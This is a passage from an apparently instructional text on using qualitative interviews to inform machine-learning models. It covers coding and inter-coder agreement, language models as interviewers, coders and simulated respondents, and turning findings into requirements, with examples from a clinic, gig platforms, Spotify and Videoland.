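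The analyst then attaches codes to passages. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deductive coding, which starts from predefined categories, from inductive coding, in which the analyst develops categories from the data. A team looking for variables it hasn't thought of should mostly code inductively, because predefined categories cover only what the team already suspected.

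In this invented passage, a patient describes her last missed appointment:

> It was the eight-forty on Tuesday. The first bus gets in at nine, so my brother was going to drive me, and then they changed his shift the night before. I rang the desk twice and it just rang. After that I left it. I'd told them in March I can't do early mornings.

| Words in the passage | Code |
|---|---|
| "The first bus gets in at nine" | Appointment before first bus |
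| "they changed his shift the night before" | Lift depends on another person's work |
| "I rang the desk twice and it just rang" | Tried to cancel, no answer |
| "After that I left it" | Gave up trying to cancel |
| "I'd told them in March" | Clinic knew of the constraint |

These codes stay close to what she said. An analyst might add a more interpretive one, such as "feels that telling the clinic is pointless", but would need to look for support elsewhere in the interview.

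As the codes accumulate, the team writes a codebook so that everyone applies them in the same way. Each entry needs a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples. The code "Tried to cancel, no answer" could cover any case where a patient tried to reach the clinic before the appointment and nobody responded. It would include an unanswered email but exclude a patient who didn't ring because nobody had answered the last time, which needs a separate code.

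Two people then code some of the same transcripts separately and compare the results. Their disagreements often expose a vague definition. Datey and Zytko, for example, differed over whether emotional harm deserved its own category or belonged with other non-physical harms. In the clinic, one coder might apply "clinic knew of the constraint" whenever a patient says she told anyone, while the other applies it only if she told the booking desk. That difference affects whether a developer can expect to find the constraint in the records.

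Next the team groups the codes into themes, sometimes only a few. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, went from 1,611 minutes of recorded interviews to 638 initial codes and then to three top-level categories. A theme is a claim about what is going on, which tells the developer more than a topic such as "transport" does. From the passage above and others like it, the clinic's team might propose the theme "Some no-shows start with a booking that the patient could not keep and could not cancel." This theme suggests the time of the first bus as a possible input variable and raises doubts about what the label measures. A single patient's interview can suggest such a theme, but the team needs interviews with several patients to support it.

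The team should then search the transcripts for patients who don't fit the theme. If another patient also had an appointment before the first bus but rang the desk and got a new time at once, the theme might apply only to the hours when the desk is busy. If a third patient says he could easily have come but forgot, the team has a reason to keep the word "some" in the theme.

Finally, the team can check its interpretation with a few participants. It helps to phrase it as a claim they can reject, such as "We think you would have cancelled if someone had answered. Is that right?" A patient may agree out of politeness, so a correction is usually more informative than a yes.

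### Measuring agreement between coders

If two coders agree on 90% of passages, the result may be good or mediocre, depending on how often they use the code. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In this invented example, two people have coded 100 passages.

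| | "Tried to cancel, no answer" | "Transport" |
|---|---|---|
| Both applied the code | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first coder applied it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second coder applied it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither applied it | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| κ | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Each coder applied the first code to 10% of passages. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% of passages, both applying the code to 1% and both leaving it off 81%. Most of their agreement was on passages that obviously have nothing to do with cancelling, and they agreed on only 5 of the 15 passages that at least one of them tagged.

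Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, and can handle rating scales and more than two coders. In a study by Guven and colleagues, two coders rated how relevant each answer was to its question, from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating 93% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.37. Nearly every answer had scored 5, so the ratings varied too little to show that the coders agreed beyond chance.

These statistics are worth calculating if the team will count codes, divide the transcripts among several people or use the codes as labels for training a model. A low value for one code is a reason to rewrite its definition before any counting begins. Two coders with the same background may share a misunderstanding, so a high value does not prove that the code is right.

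Some qualitative researchers object to using agreement statistics at all. In reflexive thematic analysis, researchers regard themes as something they create from the data, drawing on their own experience. Two people with different experiences may then read a passage differently without either being mistaken, and pressing them to agree could discard the more perceptive reading. Datey and Zytko followed this approach, as did Kapania and colleagues, who left out agreement statistics because coding was one step in their analysis and not its final product, and discussed differing interpretations in team meetings instead. Researchers in human-computer interaction rarely report such statistics, according to earlier work that Kirsten and colleagues cite.

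A developer can decide for each code whether to measure agreement between coders or have them discuss their readings. "Tried to cancel, no answer" describes an event, and two careful readers should nearly always agree about it. "Feels that telling the clinic is pointless" is an interpretation, and the team will probably learn more from a discussion between the coders than from an agreement score.

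### Language models as interviewers

Anthropic used a language model to interview 1,250 professionals. The tool, Anthropic Interviewer, drafts a plan of questions, which human researchers edit. Claude then conducts a written interview of 10 to 15 minutes, choosing follow-up questions as it goes. Afterwards, a researcher analyses the transcripts with the tool's help. Almost all participants (97.6%) rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher on a seven-point scale. However, people can enjoy an interview and still give vague answers. The participants also came from online platforms for paid tasks and were probably more comfortable than most people with being questioned by software.

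Anthropic then invited everyone with a Claude account to take part during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. A team of human interviewers could not easily interview so many people in so many languages. But the invitation missed people without a Claude account, much as an invitation in a clinic's booking app would miss patients who book by phone.

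Guven and colleagues compared a language model with human interviewers in a randomised experiment. They assigned 41 university students to a written chat with either the model or one of two trained but non-expert interviewers. The model and the interviewers used the same guide, and the students knew which kind of interviewer they had.

| | Model (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
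| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered, on average | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The model collected about 65% more text, mainly because it took three seconds to produce a question while the humans took 39. The humans got longer answers, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The difference in specificity was not significant either, though the experiment had too few students to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The extra text may be less useful than its length suggests, since seven of the model's interviews used up every follow-up the guide allowed, and the students who skipped questions may have found the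 later ones repetitive. On the first day, the model repeated questions and in one interview wrote long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four model-led interviews and revised the system.

Both the model and the human interviewers had handicaps. The model had only about 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and a stronger one would probably ask better follow-up questions. The human interviewers had to type and had no introduction to build trust. Guven and colleagues suspect that human interviewers would do considerably better face to face. They call their study the first direct comparison of data quality, although *MimiTalk* (2025) had already compared human-led and AI-led interviews, with a blind analysis of the transcripts.

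*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers that speak, recommends them for interviews in which neither follow-up questions nor emotion is central. That counts against using one for the clinic's first interviews, which depend mostly on follow-up questions. The review also suggests that AI interviewers may help with sensitive topics such as money, because people may feel less need to impress a machine. A patient might admit to software that she couldn't afford the bus fare. People could sensibly hold the first 20 or 30 interviews, and a model could then put the resulting questions to several hundred more patients. Guven and colleagues ran their model on a computer they controlled, and a clinic could do the same to avoid sending patients' stories to an outside company.

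### Language models as coders

Language models can code text quickly, but it is hard to know whether they have done it well. *TACT* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses three models from different companies. Each model separately proposes codes with supporting quotations, and an ordinary program checks that every quotation occurs in the data. Another model merges the proposals into a draft codebook. The researchers code a sample themselves before looking at the draft, because people who have seen a model's suggestions tend to adopt them. They then revise and approve the codebook. The three models apply it to all the data, and a code is kept if at least two of them assigned it. Finally, the researchers compare the result with their own coding of a second sample.

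The test used 256 online discussions about GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Zhang and colleagues had coded the discussions by hand in 2023. The basic version of TACT matched 127 of the 182 human labels, a recall of 0.70. Its precision, the share of its codes that corresponded to a human label, was 0.72, and its F1, which combines recall and precision, was 0.71. A fuller version, in which models also criticised each other's output, matched 130 labels. A single model with a simple prompt matched 113 and reached an F1 of 0.65. The model calls for all 256 discussions cost $35 for the basic version and $86 for the fuller one.

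So the models missed about 30% of what the earlier team had recorded. Not all of these omissions are errors, since the models' codes divided the material differently and the human coding may be imperfect. The models agreed more closely with the TACT researchers' own coding of 50 discussions (κ of 0.79 to 0.85), but those researchers had designed the procedure and approved the codebook. On the first attempt, the models agreed too little on 34 of the 80 codes, and the team had to consolidate the codebook and repeat the coding.

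Three models may agree because they share an error. Choudhuri and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar mistakes that together they provided only about as much information as two independent models. They also cite Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, who found that a model made more coding mistakes for some groups of respondents than for others. This matters a great deal when the purpose is to learn from people whom the existing data misrepresent. If a model misreads patients who speak through an interpreter, the analysis may omit their reasons without anyone noticing. The clinic should check the coding separately for each group it interviewed.

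Choudhuri and colleagues think their procedure may add little when two researchers could code everything within a week. A clinic with 30 short interviews is probably close to that limit, and its developers would learn more by reading the transcripts themselves. Comparisons that Kirsten and colleagues reviewed also support this, because models find many of the main themes that people find but often miss subtler ones. In one comparison, people and ChatGPT each found themes that the other had missed, which is a reason to run a model after the human analysis to see what it adds.

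Models can also be used to extract requirements, which are statements of what the software should do. Sivakumar and colleagues tested a tool called LENS on 12 interviews with staff at the cybersecurity company eSentire. At its best setting, it listed 22 requirements that interviewees had supposedly stated. These included all the requirements they had actually stated, but only 16 of the 22 (73%) were correct. Most of the errors came from treating a description of manual work as a request to automate it. The researchers chose the best of four settings using the same 12 interviews, so performance on new ones could well be lower.

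LENS also inferred 104 "latent" requirements that nobody had stated, more than six for every requirement that somebody had. Two experts from the company judged on average that 75% of them could save time, though they agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.54). The inferred requirements may be good ideas, but they are hypotheses to check with the staff. In the clinic, for example, a similar tool might infer that a patient who rings the desk to rearrange her appointments wants an app, when she may prefer that someone answer the phone.

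### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies go further and have a language model play the respondent. It answers at any hour and costs very little, and no real person has to relive a bad experience. The strongest results come from simulations of particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built more than 1,000 of them, each from a two-hour AI-led interview with a real American. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study that simulates public reactions to Canada's AI strategy, reports that Park and colleagues' simulations reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her own answers after two weeks, a simulation at that level matches 68% of them.

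That is impressive, but the method needs a long interview with each person before it can predict anything. It also predicts answers to survey questions that the researchers had already written, whereas the clinic wants to find things nobody there has thought to ask about.

Kapania and colleagues studied the simpler approach, in which the researcher only describes an imaginary person. In 2024 they asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own projects with GPT-4 playing the participant. The researchers were surprised at first by how closely the answers resembled those of real people. One found that GPT-4's remarks about the lack of control over daily life in care homes matched what older adults had told him. Most became dissatisfied after several more questions. The answers averaged more than 350 words, and one researcher complained that they were detailed but lacked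 depth. Participants in a study of ride-hailing had told stories about specific events, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, while the model tended to produce tidy lists of concerns.

The model also filled gaps with stereotypes. One researcher asked it to play a student admitted to an elite American university. When she gave no further description, it portrayed a student with ample resources and a supportive family. When she specified a low-income Latina from Texas, its answers focused on what the student's community lacked. Real participants in her research had challenged such assumptions. *Conditional Endorsement* lists related findings from other work, including that simulated answers vary less than human ones and that simulated portrayals understate differences within a group.

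Better models and richer descriptions may reduce these faults. The researchers also had some reason to be critical, because they feared that the practice would undermine their own methods. Other objections apply however good the model is. A researcher who writes the description decides in advance who the participant is, and can keep rewriting it until the answers suit her. The communities that the model imitates have not agreed to let it represent them, and they cannot refuse a question or correct an answer.

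A more practical difficulty in choosing a model's data is that GPT-4 can give a plausible account of a faulty check-in machine without any information about whether the machine at this clinic failed on 4 March. A simulated patient may still be useful for rehearsing the interview guide, because it can reveal confusing questions before real patients have to answer them. The team should exclude the simulated answers from the transcripts it analyses.

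## Turning interview findings into requirements for the model

Before a developer can use the theme "Some no-shows start with a booking that the patient could not keep and could not cancel" to train a model, someone has to decide what counts as a failed cancellation, which record would show one, and what the model should do about it. Published methods give little help with this. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 methods for turning an organisation's problem into a specification for machine learning. Fifteen listed the prediction task or the algorithm among the things a team should produce. Only four gave partial guidance on deriving the task from the problem, and none gave strong guidance.

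### From a quotation to a change

A team can at least write out its steps, so that other people can challenge each one.

| Step | Clinic example |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "I rang the desk twice and it just rang." |
| Theme | Some no-shows start with a booking that the patient could not keep and could not cancel |
| Construct | Failed cancellation |
| Definition | The patient tried to tell the clinic before the appointment, and nobody responded |
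| Indicator | Unanswered calls from the patient in the two days before the appointment |
| Change | Give these appointments their own label, separate from other no-shows |

The construct is the idea behind the theme, and the indicator is something the team can count. The last step could equally be a change to an input variable, the data, the objective, a constraint or a test.

The middle of this chain follows a social science framework that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted for evaluating generative AI. They note that it also suits other kinds of machine learning. The framework starts with a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematised concept, an explicit definition with indicators. They then build measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines or scoring rules, and use them to take measurements.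 In the clinic, the instrument would be a query of the phone system's log.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to an instrument without first writing a definition. If the clinic did this, a programmer might search only the phone log and so decide, without telling anyone, that unanswered emails don't count. A written definition would let any patient object to that decision, which few could find in the code. In Wallach and colleagues' example, a team measures demeaning text by counting certain linguistic patterns. Disabled people who read the team's definition might point out that it omits being called "inspirational", a pattern they know well.

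### Two definitions of one complaint

In interviews, people who find work through apps sometimes say that the system punishes them for things they cannot control. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers in India. Drivers complained that they got no leeway for traffic, and a delay of five minutes could count as a late start.

*Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (Hasan and Hasan, 2026) analyses 30 interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers who use sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The freelancers described 65 incidents in which a power cut, internet failure, illness or other problem interrupted their work. Most did no lasting harm, but in 21 of them the freelancers lost clients, ratings or standing on the platform. One man lost power and internet just as he was delivering a project, and got a bad review. He said of the client, "it may have seemed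 to him that I was lying."

Suppose a platform predicts how likely each freelancer is to deliver the next order late, and shows clients the low-risk freelancers first. Its developers could define the unfairness in either of these ways:

- **Leave it out.** A score is unfair if it uses a fact that the freelancer cannot change. The developers would remove inputs such as the freelancer's home district.
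- **Make allowances.** A score is unfair if it counts a failure that something outside the freelancer's control caused. The developers would add a variable that records outages.

Some evidence supports leaving out facts that people don't choose. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), a survey about predicting criminal risk, respondents were more likely to call an input fair if they thought it reflected a person's own choices. But the input's relevance affected their judgements most, so they might accept some facts that nobody chooses. Kumar and Narayanan instead propose automatically adjusting ratings for traffic, weather and restaurant delays.

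Two invented freelancers show how the resulting models differ.

| | Amina | Rafiq |
|---|---|---|
| Orders due during an outage | 5 | 0 |
| Of these, late | 3 | 0 |
| Orders due at other times | 15 | 20 |
| Of these, late | 1 | 4 |
| Late rate, all orders | 20% | 20% |
| Late rate outside outages | 7% | 20% |

If the developers leave out the home district and the model relies on each person's overall record, Amina and Rafiq get the same risk of 20%. The outages still count against Amina because they are part of her record. If the developers make allowances for the outages, her risk falls to 7% and she ranks well above Rafiq, although 15 orders are too few to be confident in that figure. Making allowances also requires the platform to know where she lives, which the other definition excludes.

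The two models also have different targets. A client who needs a file by Friday cares about the 20%, because Amina will probably keep missing about one order in five while the outages last. Someone judging her reliability as a worker should prefer the 7%. The platform could use the 20% to suggest a longer deadline and the 7% to rank her, though commercial pressure may push it to rank her by the 20%. The developers could show this table to freelancers and clients and ask which ranking seems fair, and why.

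They also need to check the indicator. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about whether a measurement is valid, and three are especially useful here:

- **Content validity** asks whether the indicator covers what the definition covers. Suppose the platform counts only outages that affect a whole region. Of the 21 lasting penalties in Bangladesh, ten followed the nationwide internet shutdown of July 2024. Another seven followed power cuts or failures at an internet provider, many of which may have been too local to appear in regional records. The other four followed illness or another absence, and the indicator would miss all of them.
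- **Predictive validity** asks whether the measurement predicts related facts. Freelancers whose late orders all fell during outages should deliver on time when the power is on.
- **Consequential validity** concerns the effects of using the measurement. If some districts record outages poorly, freelancers there would get fewer allowances.

A plausible indicator can also be wrong. In the interviews, rural freelancers described worse power and internet, but 10 of the 14 urban participants had suffered a lasting penalty, compared with 3 of the 15 in district towns and villages. The quality of the local electricity supply, which a developer might choose as an indicator, would therefore have been a poor guide to who suffered most. Hasan and Hasan suggest that urban freelancers may have had more foreign clients, who could not see what had happened. If so, the distance between freelancer and client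 matters as much as the power supply.

### Where a finding belongs

*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes model updates, such as changes to the data or the loss function, from ecosystem updates, such as changes to the interface or to who is responsible for a risk. A team can decide which updates a finding calls for by asking the questions below in order. More than one answer may be yes.

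| Question | If yes, change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm remain if every prediction were correct? | The procedure or interface | A client leaves because a freelancer has gone silent |
| Is the recorded outcome false? | The label | An app penalises a worker for a missing uniform that he was wearing |
| Is the model predicting the wrong thing? | The target | The platform wants reliability but predicts lateness from any cause |
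| Is a fact missing that would separate two cases in time for the prediction? | An input variable | The first bus arrives after the appointment |
| Are some people missing from the records? | The data | The clinic closed their files |
| Is one kind of mistake worse than another? | The objective or decision threshold | A long wait costs an hourly worker a shift |
| Must something never happen, even at a cost in accuracy? | A constraint | A documented outage lowers a freelancer's rank |

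Each change then needs a test that could show it has failed.

The question at the top of the table eliminates many potential requirements for the model. In 17 of the 21 penalties in Bangladesh, the harm came through a client, who left or hired someone else in 15 cases and gave a bad rating in two. A fairer score would not have stopped a client from leaving. One web designer had six or seven projects running when the government shut down the internet. Two of her clients had seen the news on the BBC and stayed, but the other five gave their projects to someone else. Hasan and Hasan therefore propose showing clients a notice when an outage affects a freelancer's region. They also suggest pausing response-rate calculations during outages, which is a change to the data.

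*Reputation Agent* (Toxtli and Richmond-Fuller, 2020) tested an interface that intervenes while the client is writing a review. The interface uses a classifier trained to spot reviews that blame workers for things outside their control, such as traffic, and asks the reviewer to reconsider when it finds one. In an experiment with 480 reviewers and scenarios from Uber, Upwork and Grubhub, people who used the tool focused significantly more on things the worker could control. The finding about unfair blame became a label for training the classifier and a prompt on the screen, but the platform's own scoring did not change.

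Some findings call for a change in procedure even when people ask for a change in what the app displays. Drivers in *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) wanted the app to show how their ratings and acceptance rates affected the trips they were offered. Some had also accepted trips they considered unsafe because they feared that refusing would lower their acceptance rate. A clearer display would reduce drivers' uncertainty, but if refusing does count against them, the display would only confirm their fear. The company would then have to stop penalising them for refusing unsafe trips.

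### Interviews, then a survey, then logs or an experiment

Teams usually find the categories through interviews, estimate how common they are with a survey, and then use logs or an experiment to find out whether they help. Suppose the clinic's interviews suggest three reasons for missed appointments: no bus, no answer at the desk, and forgetting. The team lists these in a questionnaire, in the patients' own words and with space for other reasons, and sends it to 400 randomly chosen patients with a recorded miss. If all 400 reply and 60 say that nobody answered when they tried to cancel, the estimate is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. In practice, many patients won't reply, and they may differ from those who do.

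A common reason for missing appointments isn't necessarily a useful input variable, because it may be just as common among patients who came. To test whether the time of the first bus helps, the developer can train the model with and without it on the same past appointments and compare the two versions on later ones. The comparison should report results for the patients who raised the problem as well as the overall average. Suppose one appointment in ten starts before the patient's first bus arrives, and the new variable cuts the average squared loss for these appointments from 0.21 to 0.17. If it changes nothing for the rest, the overall average falls by only 0.004, and a developer who looked only at that number might discard the variable.

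Logs can make an effect look like a cause. In the Bangladeshi interviews, five of the nine freelancers with backup power or a second internet connection had suffered a lasting penalty, compared with eight of the 21 without. Several freelancers had bought their equipment after a damaging disconnection, but a model trained on such data could treat owning a battery as a sign of higher risk. The developer should therefore use only facts recorded before the outcome.

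An experiment is the best way to find out whether a change helps. The platform could show an outage notice to a random half of the affected clients and count how many in each half stay. Hasan and Hasan recommend running experiments with clients and comparing freelancers' public profiles before and after the 2024 shutdown. They had no platform data and present their counts only as a description of 30 people.

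A finding may still be worth acting on after a disappointing result at this stage. If the desk fails to answer one caller in seven, the clinic should fix the phones whether or not unanswered calls predict anything.

### Requirements that appear during the work

Even careful interviews will miss some requirements, because people often can't say what they need until they see a result. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) followed a Brazilian government project for 15 months. The team was building a model to sort citizens' policy proposals by theme, on a platform that had received more than 60,000 of them. The researchers examined 43 project documents and pieces of code, and interviewed six people involved.

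They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria for judging the results. The team had formally recorded only 38 of these, including none of the 17 criteria for the project's overall success. Many of the key requirements emerged only after modelling had begun. For example, the government side rejected a list of categories that several people had handled and that seemed nearly finished. The team then adapted an official vocabulary, which the former director of the government body criticised as the language of the administration and not of the citizen. When the interviewer showed the director a table of results, the director asked whether a proposal could have only one tag, since almost every proposal involves several policies. More requirements emerged when the model was connected to the platform. The product team expected three categories with a score for each but received one category with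 three scores, and the production computers lacked the graphics processors that the developers had used in the lab.

Nobody had agreed how good the classification had to be, and one participant who expected "a high hit rate" never defined it. The researchers interviewed no citizens and found no evidence that anyone had checked the categories with the people who wrote the proposals. Some of these requirements may therefore have come late only because nobody asked earlier. A few early interviews with citizens might have revealed that one proposal can belong to several themes. The 38 out of 95 is not an estimate for other teams, because it comes from a single project and the lead author, who was on the team, reconstructed much of the history afterwards.

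Ferreira and colleagues recommend adding a "requirement revealed" field to every experiment report. They also recommend agreeing early about how experts will review a sample of outputs and what result would be acceptable. In the clinic, patients and receptionists could review 50 appointments that the team has labelled as failed cancellations. The team might promise in advance to revise its definition if the reviewers reject more than five.

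Trabelsi and colleagues similarly suggest deciding in advance which discoveries about the data should lead a team to reconsider an earlier decision, and keeping alternative versions of the task available until then. The clinic might plan to predict who will miss an appointment, but keep the option of predicting which times each patient can attend. If its attendance labels proved unreliable, it could switch to that alternative and ask patients directly about suitable times.

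### Keeping a trail back to the evidence

A year later, someone may ask why the model treats failed cancellations separately. Barker and colleagues designed the FeedbackLog to answer such questions. It opens with the state of the data, the model and its performance measures before the team consults anyone, and closes with their state afterwards. In between, each record notes whom the team consulted and why, what it showed them and what they said. It then lists the updates the team considered, the reasons for its choice and the measured effect. An entry for the clinic might look like this:

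| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whom and why | Patient 14, who has several recorded misses |
| What we showed | Her own attendance record, after she had given her account |
| Feedback | She rang twice to cancel and nobody answered (transcript 14, lines 88–93; similar passages in transcripts 3 and 21) |
| Updates considered | A separate label; unanswered calls as an input variable; a second phone line |
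| Decision | Separate label and second line. Rejected the input variable because most calls come after the clinic has decided whether to double-book |
| Effect | Measure in three months: unanswered calls, and loss on appointments before 9 a.m. |

The rejected option is worth recording because another developer will probably suggest it again.

Teams can check the trail between interviews and model decisions in both directions. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) warns that interviewers can miss requirements that are in a transcript and add others from their own knowledge. Looking for the quotation behind each model decision will expose the additions, and checking that each theme led to a decision, or to a reason for doing nothing, will expose the omissions. Software can do part of this. Hasan and Hasan linked every incident to an excerpt and a line number, and used a script to confirm that the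 excerpt was there. The script could not check whether they had understood the excerpt correctly, so they also checked every incident against its transcript themselves.

The evidence that FeedbackLogs work is thin. Barker and colleagues recruited a user-experience researcher, a developer and an engineering manager through their own networks and interviewed them about an empty template. All three expected one person to be responsible for each log. Two worried about organising large numbers of logs, and two thought that collecting contributions from colleagues could be a nuisance. These are plausible obstacles, and a team adopting the method should plan for them. But three people's expectations can't show whether teams will keep the logs up to date or whether the logs lead to better decisions for affected users.

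Practitioners also filled in three example logs for real projects. The feedback came from clinicians for an asthma chatbot, and from engineers and data scientists for television recommendations. Only the third log, for an online chlamydia treatment service, recorded consulting patients, along with clinicians and psychologists. They warned that some people might misread a question or not know the answer, so the team added an "I don't know" option but had not yet measured its effect. A log can be complete without any feedback from affected users, so the "whom" field deserves as much scrutiny as the updates.

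Barker and colleagues also warn that a log may identify the person who gave the feedback. The clinic can refer to transcripts by number, as in the entry above, and store the list of names separately.

### When the team cannot retrain the model

Many teams now build on a language model that another company trained. They can't change its training data or loss function, but they can still act on interview findings. A freelancing platform that uses such a model to review appeals against penalties could do this, for example.

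| In a model the team trains | In a system built on a language model | For the appeals reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | Facts that the software supplies with each case | Outage dates for the freelancer's district |
| Training data | Retrieval sources, the documents that the software searches for relevant passages, and examples in the instructions | The platform's policy on outages, past appeals |
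| Labels | Verdicts that people have agreed for test cases | "Not the freelancer's fault" |
| Objective and error costs | A grading rubric | Wrongly blaming someone loses more points than wrongly excusing someone |
| Constraints | Instructions, enforced by ordinary software where possible | Only a person can close an account |

Barker and colleagues observe that changes to a language model's instructions belong in the log, even though the instructions are neither data nor parameters. Unlike a loss function, a rubric does not alter the model, but it helps the team choose between versions of the system. Suppose wrongly blaming a freelancer adds three penalty points and wrongly excusing one adds one. A version that wrongly blames freelancers 4 times and wrongly excuses them 10 times gets 22 penalty points, while a version that wrongly blames them 8 times and wrongly excuses them twice gets 26.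 The platform would choose the first version, although it makes more mistakes in total. A rubric is one of the instruments in Wallach and colleagues' framework, so freelancers should help define "fault" before anyone writes the scoring rules.

Interviews are a good source of test cases. The team could turn 40 incidents from the interviews into pairs of appeals that are identical except that an outage occurred in only one of them. The team should count a pair as correct only if the system decides both appeals correctly, because a system that excuses everyone would get half of the 80 appeals right but fail all 40 pairs. It should also run the test without the outage records, to see whether the system reports that it lacks the information or decides without it.

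Some complaints will call for a change of procedure. One worker told Kumar and Narayanan that a platform's chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues", and workers wanted to speak to a person. Better instructions might improve the chatbot's answers, but the platform would still have to employ someone to speak to workers.

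## Choosing the input variables

Interviews can suggest a variable missing from the records, change how a developer interprets an existing one, or give reasons to leave one out. For example, a clinic's booking website might record how often each patient opened the page before choosing a time. A developer could take repeated visits as a sign of commitment, until a patient explains that she kept looking for an appointment she could reach by the first bus and never found one. The music service Spotify had a similar difficulty interpreting scrolling.

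### Why people open Spotify's home screen

Spotify wanted to predict from people's behaviour whether they were satisfied with the rows of playlists, artists and albums suggested on its home screen. Unlike people using a search engine, people who open a home screen don't type what they want. Lalmas and Mehrotra (2021), who worked on Spotify's study, point out in their summary of it, *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, that scrolling can be a good sign if someone wants to browse but a bad sign if she wants to hear something at once.

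The researchers began by interviewing 12 users face to face. With so few interviews, they could easily have missed a less common reason. They then put a survey inside the app, which asked people why they were on the home screen and how satisfied they were. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023), in *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling*, report that the survey sampled 3 million American iPhone users and that 4.5% responded. People could also answer in their own words, and an algorithm grouped these answers to find further reasons. The study, published in 2019, ended up with eight:

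- The home screen was simply the first screen shown
- To get quickly to playlists or saved music
- To discover new music to play now
- To play music that suits a mood or activity
- To find something in particular
- To find background music
- To save new music or follow playlists for later
- To explore artists or albums more deeply

The first reason on the list is hardly a purpose, but without it, people who had landed on the home screen by default would have had to pick a reason that wasn't true.

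The most informative signals depended on what people wanted. The time they took to reach the music revealed a lot about their satisfaction when they wanted their saved music, but little when they wanted background music. When they were exploring an artist, whether they saved or downloaded tracks mattered more.

### Three models that use the reason differently

An invented example shows why it matters how a model uses the reason. Suppose each cell of this table covers the same number of visits.

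| Reason for the visit | Satisfied after little scrolling | Satisfied after a lot of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Play saved music quickly | 80% | 40% |
| Discover new music | 40% | 80% |

A developer who ignored the reason would conclude that scrolling is useless as an input, because 60% of people are satisfied whether they scroll or not.

Lalmas and Mehrotra describe three models. The global model treats the reason as one more input. In a simple version, it calculates a score, and a higher score means a higher probability of satisfaction:

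score = baseline + w × scrolling + adjustment for the reason

The weight w is the same for everyone, so the model cannot represent that scrolling for one reason is bad and scrolling for another is good. It would predict 60% for all four cells even though the reason is one of its inputs.

The per-intent approach trains a separate model for each reason for visiting, which the researchers call an "intent". One model can then learn that scrolling lowers satisfaction, while another learns that scrolling raises it. But each model learns only from visits with one intent, and rare intents may have too few visits.

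The multi-level model is a compromise. It fits all the reasons together and assumes that they have something in common, so that a reason with little data can borrow from the others. For a weight that differs between reasons, the result is roughly:

weight used = n/(n + k) × weight from this reason's own visits + k/(n + k) × average weight across reasons

Here n is the number of visits with that reason, and k is larger when the data are noisy or the reasons are alike. If the weight estimated from a reason's own visits is −2, the average weight across reasons is −0.4 and k is 50, the model would use −1.2 with 50 visits and −1.98 with 5,000.

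Spotify tested the models on about 200,000 survey judgements from 116,000 users. The global model was barely better than random guessing, and did worse without the reason. The per-intent models did much better. The multi-level model was over 20% more accurate than the global model, beat seven of the eight per-intent models by 4–14% and roughly matched the eighth. Lalmas and Mehrotra do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative improvements. If the global model was right 50% of the time, a 20% improvement could mean 70% or 60%, respectively.

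### Videoland repeats the study

Bénédict and colleagues repeated the study at Videoland, a Dutch video streaming service with a little over a million users. They drew up the list of reasons without new interviews, working with the company's user-experience specialists, who had already conducted many interviews and surveys on related topics. Four of the eight reasons were "decisive", such as continuing a series or looking for a specific title, and four were "explorative", such as looking for something new.

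A fifth of the people who logged in saw the survey, after seven seconds on the homepage. About 3% of them responded, which left 2,632 usable answers. Of the respondents, 3.6% wrote something under "other", and the researchers read all these remarks and found no new reason to add to the list. The list therefore seems to have suited the people who answered, though the other 97% may have come for different reasons. Respondents also bookmarked titles about three times as often as users in general. People who bookmark may be more willing to answer surveys, or some respondents may have learned from the survey that they could bookmark.

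As at Spotify, the meaning of an action depended on the reason. For most of the decisive reasons, people who searched more were less satisfied. People looking for a genre also disliked having to search, but were happy to spend time reading descriptions of series.

Yet adding the reason hardly improved the predictions. In predicting a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, the main model was right 81% of the time with or without the reason, because it classified practically everyone as satisfied. In predicting the top rating, a more flexible model built from decision trees did worse with the reason (57%) than without it (63%). The reason appeared to help only in predicting the lowest rating.

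| Model predicting the lowest rating | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and reason | 92% | 28% | 20% |
| Decision trees, behaviour only | 86% | 23% | 38% |
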